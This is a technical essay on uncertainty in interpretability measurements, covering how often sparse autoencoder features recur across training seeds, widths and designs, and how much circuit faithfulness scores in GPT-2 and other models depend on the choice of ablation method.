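An overall share doesn't tell anyone which features to trust. Gerasimov's team estimated a separate probability for each feature by training 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each on a billion tokens and each with different initial weights. They picked one SAE as an anchor and counted in how many of the other $N = 95$ each of its features had a match:

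$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left\{\max_j \cos\!\left(\mathbf{w}_i^{(0)}, \mathbf{w}_j^{(r)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}.$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i^{(0)}$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the anchor, $\mathbf{w}_j^{(r)}$ is a direction in run $r$, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the seeds are independent, the count $N\hat p_i$ is binomial with success probability $p_i$, the feature's true reappearance probability.

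The mean of $\hat p_i$ was about 0.75, but few features had values near the mean. Many recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if $\hat p_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. For GPT-2 layer 7, one of their tables lists 52% of features as stable and 10% as unstable. Another table, for nominally the same settings, lists 45% and 8%, so these shares are uncertain by several percentage points.

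Unstable features are mostly about spelling. A typical explanation of an unstable feature is 'the substring "Tor" at the start of words', while a typical explanation of a stable one is 'the phrase "so as to"' and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appears in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% for stable ones.

The team then tested how much each group matters by masking features, that is, setting them to zero and rebuilding the activation from the rest. Unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones), so the team compared masking a set of stable features with masking four times as many unstable ones. Masking the unstable features barely changed the quality of the reconstruction, but masking the stable ones reduced it considerably. GPT-2's next-token predictions showed the same pattern when the team fed the masked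 reconstructions back into the model. These results are averages over random draws of features, so a particular unstable feature could still matter for a particular claim.

### Why 30% and 0.75 do not contradict each other

The average of $p_i$ over a dictionary is the share of its features that one further run should reproduce, so 0.75 and 30% are the same kind of quantity, although they came from different measurements.

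One difference is the matching rule, which can greatly change the share of features that match. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied a loose and a strict rule to the same SAEs, trained on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48% of features passed the loose rule, a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% passed Paulo and Belrose's stricter test, which also involves the encoder. In some of their language-model SAEs, about 50% of features passed the loose rule and 35% passed the strict one.

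Paulo and Belrose's Llama dictionary is also eight times as wide as the GPT-2 one, and it describes a different model, at an MLP's output instead of the running total of all layers so far (the "residual stream"). Both location and width can change stability a lot. In GPT-2, Gerasimov's team found 22% of features unstable at layer 4 and 3% at layer 10. Quadrupling the width to 65,536 hardly affected the stable share at GPT-2's layer 7, but it raised the unstable share from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Because the two studies differ in all these ways, comparing them cannot show how much of the gap each difference explains.

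### How many runs does a stability claim need?

Few researchers can train 96 SAEs. Suppose a team trains five SAEs in addition to its original one and finds its feature in all five. The estimated probability that the feature reappears, $\hat p$, is then 1. The usual formula for the standard uncertainty of this estimate, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives zero, even though five runs can't establish that the feature will always reappear.

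A better approach is to ask which values of $p$ would make this result surprising. The chance of $n$ successes in $n$ runs is $p^n$. Setting it to 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% lower bound:

$$p_{\text{low}}^{\,n} = 0.05, \qquad p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For $n = 5$ the bound is 0.549, so the result supports only the claim that the feature reappears in more than about 55% of runs.

| Further runs, all successful | Lower bound for $p$ |
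|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 59 | 0.95 |
| 95 | 0.97 |

To claim a reappearance probability of at least 0.95, a team needs the feature to reappear in 59 out of 59 runs. Even in the 96-SAE study, a feature could count as stable with 91 matches out of 95, which gives a lower confidence bound of about 0.91.

A prior distribution can turn the same result into a standard uncertainty. If every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible beforehand, five successes in five runs give a mean of 0.86 and a standard uncertainty of 0.12. A prior based on earlier studies may be more realistic, since many features in the GPT-2 study had probabilities near 1. Suppose, as an invented example, that 52% of features have $p = 0.99$, 10% have $p = 0.02$, and the rest are spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.95. About 91% of the features that reappear in all five runs would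 then have $p = 0.99$. This is much more encouraging than a bound of 0.55, but it assumes that the new SAE resembles the ones behind the prior.

All these calculations also depend on what varied between the runs. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov's team and Lim's team all kept the order of the training data fixed. Their results cover the effect of the initial weights, but another laboratory repeating the work would probably also use different text or a different order. Lim's team expects the fixed order to make features easier to match, so a budget based on their numbers may understate the variation between laboratories.

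Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had initialised every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, with the same seed. The seed's effect is therefore systematic for everyone who uses the collection, and features that match across layers may do so partly because they had the same starting point.

### Sparsity and training length

TopK SAEs become less stable as $k$, the number of features active at once, increases. Lim's team trained SAEs with 8,192 dictionary entries on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using three seeds for each value of $k$. After a billion tokens, 64.2% of features were stable at $k = 64$, 55.7% at $k = 128$ and 3.4% at $k = 256$. At $k = 256$, 69% of entries were never active, but even among the live features only about 16% were stable.

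"Stable" means less here than in the GPT-2 study, because a feature only has to match in both other seeds. A feature that reappears in only half of all runs would pass one time in four, so the 64% includes some features that would not count as stable if more seeds were run.

The effect does have the same direction across studies. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues saw the stable share fall from 62% at $k = 32$ to 50% at $k = 80$. Over the same range, the explained variance, which is the fraction of the variation in activations that the SAE reconstructs, rose from 0.862 to 0.902. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap at higher $k$. A researcher who increases $k$ to improve reconstruction can therefore expect fewer features to recur.

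Longer training increases the share of stable features, with diminishing gains. Among the features that were clearly stable or clearly unstable in Lim's experiment at $k = 64$, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. Gerasimov's team trained for up to 10 billion tokens on GPT-2. The unstable share fell early, then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

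The effect of the seed can differ between laboratories. Jedryszek and Crook also trained TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, at values of $k$ from 40 to 320. In their ordinary SAEs, fewer than 10% of features had a decoder match above 0.7 in another seed. Lim and colleagues report 64% for the same model and layer at $k = 64$. Jedryszek and Crook's dictionaries were twice as wide, but that difference seems too small to explain the gap. Until the cause is known, an author can't safely take the seed component of a new SAE's uncertainty budget from a paper on a similar SAE.

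### The type of SAE

In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, the features of SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty (the older design) overlapped more between seeds than those of TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues compared five designs on GPT-2 layer 7, each with a dictionary of 16,384 entries. BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a whole batch of tokens instead of for each token. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

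| Design | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

In this table, the designs that reconstruct the activations better are less stable, so the most stable design produces a dictionary that leaves out more of what is in the activations.

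Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, got the opposite ranking on Pythia-160M, with TopK and BatchTopK ahead of the ReLU design. Their measure is the mean cosine similarity over all Hungarian pairs, which reached about 0.80 for TopK. That doesn't mean 80% of features recurred. The measure also counts rarely active features as much as common ones, and their ReLU SAE had many rarely active features, which matched poorly. For each design, they reported results from the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 is close to a best case. The stability ranking thus depends on the measure and the tuning, and isn't settled.

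### Dictionary width

Changing the width affects features more than changing the seed does, at least in the small GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained with an L1 penalty. Between SAEs of the same size, 94% of features had a match with cosine similarity above 0.7. But 657 of the 1,536 features in a larger SAE (43%) had no such match in a 768-feature SAE. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE also reconstructs text containing the phrase worse than other text.

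A wider dictionary also combines features that a narrower one keeps separate. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and each shape, so two are active for a blue square. A larger SAE with nine features can use one for each combination, so only one is active at a time. Training rewards sparsity, so it favours the nine combined features even though they add no information.

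Leask and colleagues looked for features that combine more basic ones by training a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE approximated each direction using about four of its 2,304 more basic directions. For example, it broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. The decomposition is incomplete, since it explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. But a language model given descriptions of the parts picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

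Song and colleagues studied width on artificial data, where the true features are known. With 160 dictionary entries for 80 true features, a TopK SAE recovered the true directions with a mean cosine of 0.95, but agreement between two runs was only 0.77, because the spare entries allow several good ways of covering the same features. With 80 entries for 800 true features, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60. The number of features in a real model is unknown, so researchers can't choose a width to match it.

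An uncertainty budget for a claim about what the model itself represents should include the dependence on SAE width as part of the definitional uncertainty, but it should leave out other widths if the claim is about SAEs of a stated width.

### Remedies that raise stability

Weight regularisation adds a penalty on the size of the SAE's own weights to the training objective. Jedryszek and Crook used the sum of the squared weights:

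$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\left(\|W_{\text{enc}}\|^2 + \|W_{\text{dec}}\|^2\right),$$

where $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ contain the encoder and decoder vectors. Since training fixes every decoder vector at length 1, the penalty in practice acts on the encoder. With $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, the share of live features that passed the strict matching test in Pythia-70M rose from under 2% to about 35%.

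However, the penalty killed about 90% of the dictionary. At $k = 40$, only 1,699 of 16,384 features survived. Thirty-five percent of 1,699 is about 600 shared features, compared with at most about 330 before, so the number of shared features grew much less than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mainly selects a smaller width, but they didn't test this by training an unregularised SAE of that size.

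They also report that steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations to influence its text, succeeded in 13.0% of trials with the penalty and 6.3% without. These rates include only features with a valid explanation, which was all 300 sampled features without the penalty but only 185 of 300 with it. If the other 115 had all failed, the rate with the penalty would be 8.0%, and its difference from 6.3% could easily be due to chance.

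Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities and briefly trained the result as a new SAE. Its explained variance was about the same as that of an ordinary TopK SAE, so in this case selecting for stability didn't worsen reconstruction. The method does require more computing time, to train the extra SAEs. Some features' reappearance probabilities also fell during the final training, which suggests that less stable directions are useful for reconstruction.

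### Estimating stability from a single run

Lim and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to identify stable features. For each feature in one trained SAE, they computed six statistics:

- how often the feature is active,
- its average activation when active,
- how much the reconstruction error grows without it,
- the length of its encoder vector,
- its encoder offset,
- its "neighbour crowding", the mean cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

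They then fitted a logistic regression, which combines the six statistics into a score between 0 and 1, to features whose stability they already knew from three seeds. They measured its success by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature scores higher than a randomly chosen unstable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The six statistics together reached 0.869, crowding alone reached 0.816, and frequency alone reached only 0.610. Frequency therefore seems to predict poorly whether an individual feature is stable, even though Song and colleagues had found that frequent features match better on average, with a mean cosine of 0.96 for the most frequent group and 0.51 for the rarest.

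The AUROC covers the easier cases, because the team excluded features that matched in only one of the other two seeds and those active fewer than 100 times in 1.3 million tokens. But frequency's disadvantage grew slightly when they used five seeds to label the features, so the result doesn't depend on having only three.

The regression also works on SAEs for other models. A regression fitted on Pythia-70M scored 0.846 on Pythia-160M, nearly as well as one fitted on Pythia-160M (0.852). It scored 0.772 on GPT-2 small when the team rescaled each statistic by its mean and standard deviation in the GPT-2 SAE. A regression fitted on GPT-2 small scored 0.823. With the Pythia scaling, the transferred regression scored 0.414, worse than guessing. Training length also matters, since a regression fitted after 50 million tokens scored at most 0.697 on SAEs trained for a billion.

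An author with a single SAE could use such a regression to estimate the seed component without retraining. They would compute the six statistics, rescale them within that SAE, and apply a regression fitted on SAEs with similar settings. This is a Type B evaluation, and the budget would list the estimated probability that the feature recurs.

The raw score needs correcting before it can be read as the probability that a feature is stable, because Lim and colleagues weighted stable and unstable features equally when fitting the regression, although 76% of the labelled features were stable at $k = 64$ after a billion tokens. If the regression is otherwise accurate, multiplying the odds by 0.76/0.24 corrects for this, so a score of 0.5 becomes a probability of 0.76. This is the probability that the feature matches in both of two further runs as opposed to neither. If an important conclusion rests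 on one feature, training several more SAEs is more informative than the score.

### A useful decomposition, or a choice of axes?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activation space rather than a list of the features a model truly uses. The training objective has many local optima, and the seed determines which one training reaches. In their experiments, larger dictionaries overlapped less across seeds, so scaling up didn't make the results converge. The many interpretable orphans and Leask's finding that wider SAEs merge features also fit the view that there may be many reasonable ways to divide up the space.

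Gerasimov and colleagues offer a more specific account of the unstable features. The seed might determine which directions the autoencoder uses to describe a real region of activation space. Similarly, any two non-parallel directions in a plane can serve as its axes, so two people who choose independently will usually describe the same plane with different axes.

They built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions to test whether this mechanism could produce instability. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly each time. The 20 features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, although the plane itself recurred much better than chance.

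The real SAEs show something similar. GPT-2's unstable features have an effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions they fill) of 59–65% of the 768 available, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable features. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also account well for the unstable features in another. But 60% of 768 is about 460 dimensions, far more than the two in a plane, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the variance of arbitrary directions. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

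Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded regions were more stable. They had expected the reverse, because they thought crowding would leave more freedom in choosing directions. They also checked whether a crowded feature might pass the 0.7 threshold just because some arbitrary direction in its region was close to it. Stable features and their matches were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 at $k = 64$, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. This is good evidence that the stable features are the same in each run, but it is less informative about the unstable features, which the choice-of-axes account is meant to explain.

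Another check on the stable features is to train SAEs on a model with random weights. When Gerasimov's team did this with GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although many features still received explanations with high scores. Stability therefore depends on something GPT-2 learned, and a high-scoring explanation is not evidence that a feature reflects what the model learned.

Song and colleagues are more optimistic and argue that high consistency is attainable. They adapt a theorem that gives conditions under which two dictionaries must be the same, apart from order and scale. Both must reconstruct the data exactly with at most $k$ active features, different sparse combinations must always give different outputs, and the data must include a suitable set of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ examples, where $m$ is the width. For $m = 16{,}384$ and $k = 64$, this is about $10^{363}$ examples.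 Real SAEs train on billions of tokens at most and reconstruct imperfectly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee consistency for them. However, its conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. In a small artificial case where the formula gives 940,800 examples, a TopK SAE trained on 50,000 recovered the true features with a mean cosine of 0.97.

Which account is right affects the choice of measurand. If the seed only determines the axes, an author could make a claim about a subspace and report how well that subspace recurs. This claim would have much less seed uncertainty than one about a single direction in the subspace. If there are many equally good decompositions, an author making a claim about a feature has to name the SAE it came from, and the feature's recurrence in other SAEs is a separate finding. Neither matched directions nor matched activations show that two features play the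 same role in the model's computation. Lim and colleagues point out that showing this would take experiments that intervene on both features.

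## How much does a faithfulness score depend on the ablation, and is that spread an error?

Interventions are already the standard test for circuits. Wang and colleagues used one type of ablation to get their faithfulness score of 87% for the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. When Miller and colleagues retested the same circuit in 2024, they got scores from below 0% to above 100%, depending on the ablation method. Whether that range belongs in an uncertainty budget depends on why the methods give different scores.

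### Six choices behind one score

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation by six choices:

- Granularity is the size of the parts in the graph, such as whole layers, attention heads and MLPs, single neurons, or SAE features.
- Component is the kind of object the researcher ablates. Ablating a node changes what every later part of the model receives from it. Ablating an edge changes what one later part receives, and ablating a branch affects a single path from input to output.
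- Value is what replaces the original activation.
- Token positions are the places in the prompt where the replacement happens, either all of them or only some.
- Direction is whether the researcher runs a clean prompt and destroys information, or runs a corrupted prompt and restores activations from the clean one.
- Set is whether the researcher intervenes on the circuit or on everything outside it, its complement.

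The result that counts as success depends on both the direction and the set. On a clean prompt, ablating the circuit should make the model fail, and ablating the complement should not. On a corrupted prompt, restoring the circuit's clean activations should bring back the right answer, and restoring the complement's should not. The 87% comes from ablating the complement on clean prompts.

### What each replacement value removes

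It helps to split a component's activation on a prompt $x$ into two parts,

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x),$$

where $\mu$ is the average over a set of reference prompts and $\delta(x)$ is whatever is particular to $x$. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to compare zero and mean ablation, and it works for the other common kinds too. In the indirect object task, every prompt calls for a name, so that information can sit in $\mu$. Which name is right varies from prompt to prompt, so it has to be in $\delta(x)$.

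| Ablation | Replacement for $a(x)$ | What happens to the information |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Removes both $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$ |
| Mean | $\mu$ | Removes $\delta(x)$ and keeps $\mu$ |
| Resample | $\mu + \delta(x')$, from another prompt $x'$ | Removes $\delta(x)$, keeps $\mu$ and adds $\delta(x')$ |
| Counterfactual | The activation on a partner prompt matched to $x$ | Removes only what differs between the two partners |
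| Noise | The activation after adding random noise to the prompt's token embeddings | Blurs $\delta(x)$, so some of it can survive |

The names aren't standard. Miller and colleagues use "resample" for any replacement taken from another prompt, including a matched one.

Replacing a component's value can worsen the model's performance in two ways, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about $x$, which is the effect the researcher wants to study. Spoofing is a side effect in which the new value carries information of its own, so later components treat $x$ as a different prompt or as something unlike anything in training.

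One of the retests by Miller and colleagues contains a clear case of spoofing. Pythia-2.8B has to say whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With the whole model mean-ablated, it is right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. With the whole model resample-ablated, it is right 0% of the time, because the replacement activations come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, and the model names that sport. So 0% with resample ablation and 33% with mean ablation both mean that no useful information got through. The circuit under test also scored 0% with resample ablation, but far more with mean ablation. The people who found this circuit were looking for where the model recalls the fact and never claimed that the circuit was complete, so the 0% doesn't refute them.

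### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues ablated nodes, took into account the token positions in their circuit, and replaced activations with averages over about seven prompts per sentence template. Miller and colleagues varied each of these three choices.

Ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, so ablating edges at specific positions matches their hypothesis most closely. The median score for that method was well above 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also lowered the score, regardless of the other options.

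A score below 0% means the circuit prefers the wrong name. A score above 100% means it prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does, which can happen if the ablated parts reduced the preference for the right name. Researchers disagree about whether such a circuit is better or worse than one at exactly 100%. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, traces this disagreement to two uses of the word "faithfulness". Some researchers want to find the parts that help with a task, so they consider a higher score better. Others want to find every part that affects the task, including those that hurt performance, and they treat any distance from 100% as a fault. The benchmark has a separate metric for each use.

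The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts averaged for mean ablation. This fits the lower scores for resampling, because mean ablation with a single prompt is the same as resample ablation. An average over $k$ independent prompts is $\mu$ plus noise with a standard deviation $1/\sqrt{k}$ times that of a single prompt, so with seven prompts the noise is still 38% as large as with one. A small averaging set would therefore give a score between those of the two methods, which suggests that the 87% score was partly a result of using only seven prompts per template.

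Finally, Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they averaged the percentages for single prompts instead of dividing the two mean logit differences.

### Why single prompts give extreme scores

With the method fixed, scores varied widely between prompts. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, was as wide as 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues call this concerning because a circuit could average close to 100% by scoring far too high on some prompts and far too low on others. They think a good circuit should also have low variance.

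Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reply that the variation is "largely benign" and that the extreme scores mostly come from dividing by a number close to zero. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.01 on another. A circuit that gives 3.8 on the first and 0.21 on the second is off by 0.2 both times, but it scores 95% on the first and 2,100% on the second.

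To check this, they looked for a separate circuit for each prompt, so no circuit had to compromise between prompts. They measured unfaithfulness as the distance of the faithfulness ratio from 1, so 0 is perfect. On a subject–verb agreement task in GPT-2 small, most prompts of one template had low unfaithfulness, but one reached about 20. Adding edges made that prompt worse, from 0.27 with 31 edges to about 80 with a larger circuit. The worst ratios tended to occur on prompts where the full model's response was smallest. The plain difference between circuit and model instead grew with the size of the response. If the circuits for the extreme prompts were defective, we would expect large plain differences there too. The team found the same trends for three tasks in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

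The second part of Wu and colleagues' explanation is what they call selective contribution scaling. When a model responds more strongly, its most important edges contribute disproportionately more, while the many minor edges hardly change. A circuit of fixed size therefore captures a smaller share of a weak response than of a strong one. I would count that as a real but minor limitation of the circuit, since it leaves out more of what matters on prompts that produce weak responses.

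The reply explains the scores in the tens of thousands of percent well, but it explains the interquartile range less well, because a few outliers can't affect that range. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on this task is 3.56, so on a typical prompt the denominator is far from zero, and a miss of 25 percentage points is about 0.9 in logit difference. The concern that high and low scores cancel out therefore still applies to ordinary prompts.

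Wu and colleagues also argue that the ratio of means is the better summary. Algorithms that average edge scores over prompts in effect explain the model's total response, and the ratio of means measures how much of that total the circuit recovers. It also gives little weight to prompts with weak responses, where a percentage isn't very informative.

### Why more prompts do not close the gap

An interquartile range of 50 points would correspond to a standard deviation of $50/1.35 \approx 37$ points if the scores were normally distributed. The standard error of their mean is then

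$$\frac{37}{\sqrt{100}} = 3.7 \text{ points for 100 prompts}, \qquad \frac{37}{\sqrt{10{,}000}} \approx 0.4 \text{ points for 10,000}.$$

Suppose two ablations would give faithfulness scores of 87% and 105% with unlimited prompts (invented figures). With 100 prompts each, the 95% intervals are roughly 87 ± 7 and 105 ± 7. With 10,000 each, they are roughly 87 ± 0.7 and 105 ± 0.7. The extra prompts only make it more certain that the two methods disagree.

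The real scores aren't normally distributed, and outliers make this a bigger problem when percentages are averaged. A single prompt at 20,000% raises the average of 100 prompts by about 200 percentage points.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used a bootstrap to estimate the sampling noise in faithfulness scores. It redrew each test set twice with replacement and compared the same circuit's score on the two versions. The median noise estimate was 5.6 points, which is useful for one line of a budget but small next to a range of more than 100 points between ablation methods.

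### Evidence from other models

The retest of the indirect object circuit covered only GPT-2 small. Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in the athlete circuit and in a circuit for completing Python documentation, where mean ablation of edges gave much better results than resample ablation. Later studies cover more models and suggest that some kinds of conclusion are more fragile than others.

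Mueller and colleagues used edge attribution patching to find circuits with either mean or counterfactual ablation, then tested all of them with counterfactual ablation. They scored each method by the average distance of faithfulness from 1 over many circuit sizes, so 0 is best and random circuits get about 0.7. The circuits found with counterfactual ablation scored better in all eleven combinations of model and task, including those with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The gap was large for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small (0.03 against 0.29) and small for difficult science questions in Llama (0.18 against 0.20). As the team points out, this is expected because these circuits were tested in nearly the same way as they were found. On a model trained to contain a known circuit, mean ablation was slightly better at recovering the right edges. A good faithfulness score can therefore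 partly reflect using the same ablation for the search and the test.

The choice between node-level and edge-level tests can matter even more. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a task of copying a token from earlier in the prompt. It tested each circuit once with only the circuit's own edges intact, and once with every outgoing edge of its source nodes intact, which the paper describes as the more common practice. Keeping the extra edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. For the indirect object circuit, the stricter edge-level test had given the higher score. The two studies use different metrics, but because their results differ in opposite directions, no standard correction can be added to a node-level score to convert it into an edge-level one.

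Comparisons between circuits seem to depend less on the choice of ablation than absolute scores do. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They found that ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs hurts the task about as much as ablating another task's circuit. They used zero ablation and report that their conclusions still held when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation. An absolute score such as 87% includes the ablation's full effect, but part of that effect cancels in a comparison like this because both circuits undergo the same ablation, much as a shared calibration error cancels in a difference.

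Reporting has improved only partly. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) includes an "operator audit", which measures the effect of the same attention heads under removal and under patching in both directions. But *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often still don't explicitly state the replacement value, the metric and the reference prompts.

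### A model in which both answers are right

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained network, so it is hard to tell whether two ablations disagree because one is wrong. Miller and colleagues therefore used models whose workings are known. A compiler called Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer that runs the program exactly.

One of these models, X-Proportion, reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w" the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. It has two layers but doesn't use the first attention layer or the second MLP, which leaves four nodes: the input, the first MLP, the second layer's attention head, and the output.

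The dispute is about the edge from the input to the attention head. This edge carries both the letters and their positions, but the head uses only the positions, which are the same in every string. Resample ablation replaces the edge's value with one from another string, so the positions stay the same and the output doesn't change. By this test, the edge is not part of the circuit. Zero ablation removes the positions and the model fails, so the edge is part of the circuit by that test.

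Conmy and colleagues had used this model in 2023 to test three algorithms for finding circuits. All three relied on resample ablation or an approximation to it, but the researchers graded them against a "true" circuit based on zero ablation, and none recovered it fully. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges and graded all three against the circuit for resample ablation, which all three recovered perfectly.

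Here the program is known exactly and there is no sampling error, yet the two ablations give different results for an edge. Both results are correct. Zero ablation identifies everything the model needs to produce its output, including position information, while resample ablation identifies what the model needs to distinguish one string from another. Averaging the two results, or reporting their difference as an error bar, would describe neither circuit.

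### A test for sorting the choices

The example suggests a general test. If two options for the same choice would still give different scores without sampling error, how to treat the difference depends on the claim the score is meant to support.

- If the claim already settles the choice, using the other option is a mistake. The researcher should redo the measurement, or estimate the resulting bias and correct for it.
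- If the claim leaves the choice open, but someone can say in plain words what one option includes and the other leaves out, the choice defines the measurand. The author should pick an option and state it, and the difference between options stays out of the budget.
- If the claim leaves the choice open and nobody can describe such a difference, the choice is arbitrary. The spread between reasonable options then belongs in the budget.

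The plain-words condition keeps authors from eliminating every inconvenient spread by narrowing the definition of what they measure. For example, "faithfulness under resample ablation with random seed 7" is a precise definition, but no reader wants to know about seed 7 in particular.

The results below come from applying the test to the claim that a certain set of edges between heads and MLPs, at certain token positions, is enough for GPT-2 small to pick the right name.

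| Choice | Result of the test | What the researcher should do |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Defines the measurand | State that the parts are heads and MLPs |
| Component | Settled by the claim | Ablate edges; ablating nodes is a mistake |
| Value, zero or mean | Defines the measurand | State whether the circuit must also work out that a name comes next |
| Value, mean or resample | Disputed | State the option and report the score under the other |
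| Token positions | Settled by the claim | Respect the stated positions |
| Direction | Settled by the claim | Run clean prompts and ablate |
| Set | Defines the measurand | Ablate the complement to test whether the circuit is enough |

The entries for component and token positions follow Miller and colleagues, who say that the test should match the way the circuit is specified and that the other choices often have no clearly correct option. On direction, they note that clean activations restored to a circuit can travel along edges outside it. Restoring is therefore the wrong way to test whether the circuit is enough by itself, though it would suit the weaker claim that restoring these parts brings the behaviour back.

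The choice of which components to ablate makes a practical difference as well as a logical one. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which adapts models to low-resource languages, tested a comparison group of "near-zero" heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The group had high faithfulness when all other heads were zero-ablated, but removing it did much less damage than removing the circuit's heads. A group of heads can therefore look sufficient without being necessary, so a sufficiency score can't replace a necessity score, or vice versa.

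The details of each ablation method also need sorting, because some have a right answer and others are arbitrary. Mean ablation aims to use the true average $\mu$, so estimating it from too few prompts introduces a bias that a larger set mostly removes. In resample ablation, the choice of prompts that supply the replacements is arbitrary, so a researcher should draw them several times and include the scatter in the uncertainty budget.

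### Where the sorting is disputed

The main disagreement is about the replacement value. Li and Janson argue that there is a best choice. They define a component's importance by the best performance the model could have had without it, and replace the activation with whichever constant $a^*$ does the least damage. Let $g(a)$ be the expected loss, relative to the full model's predictions, when the component always has the value $a$. If the replacement $A$ doesn't depend on the prompt, as in zero, mean and random resample ablation, then

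$$\mathbb{E}[g(A)] \;\ge\; \min_a g(a) = g(a^*).$$

Every such method removes all information about the prompt from the component, so the paper attributes any damage beyond $g(a^*)$ to spoofing. By the sorting test, this excess is a bias that researchers should correct by using optimal ablation.

For the median component of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, resample ablation nearly six times as much, and mean ablation three times as much. The hand-found circuit looks fairly good under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss, but poor under the other methods, where automatically found circuits with fewer edges had 84–85% less loss.

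Li and Janson take this as a point in favour of their method, since the hand-found circuit rests on a careful study of the model. But they assume the circuit is right in order to validate the measure that would be used to judge it. The inequality is sound, but it makes optimal ablation the right choice only if the goal is to measure the best performance possible without the component. Someone who wants the circuit to include the mechanism for producing a name has a reason to prefer zero ablation, because a well-chosen constant can supply the information that a name comes next. Finding the constants also requires training, and Mueller and colleagues could apply even a simplified version of optimal ablation only to their smaller models.

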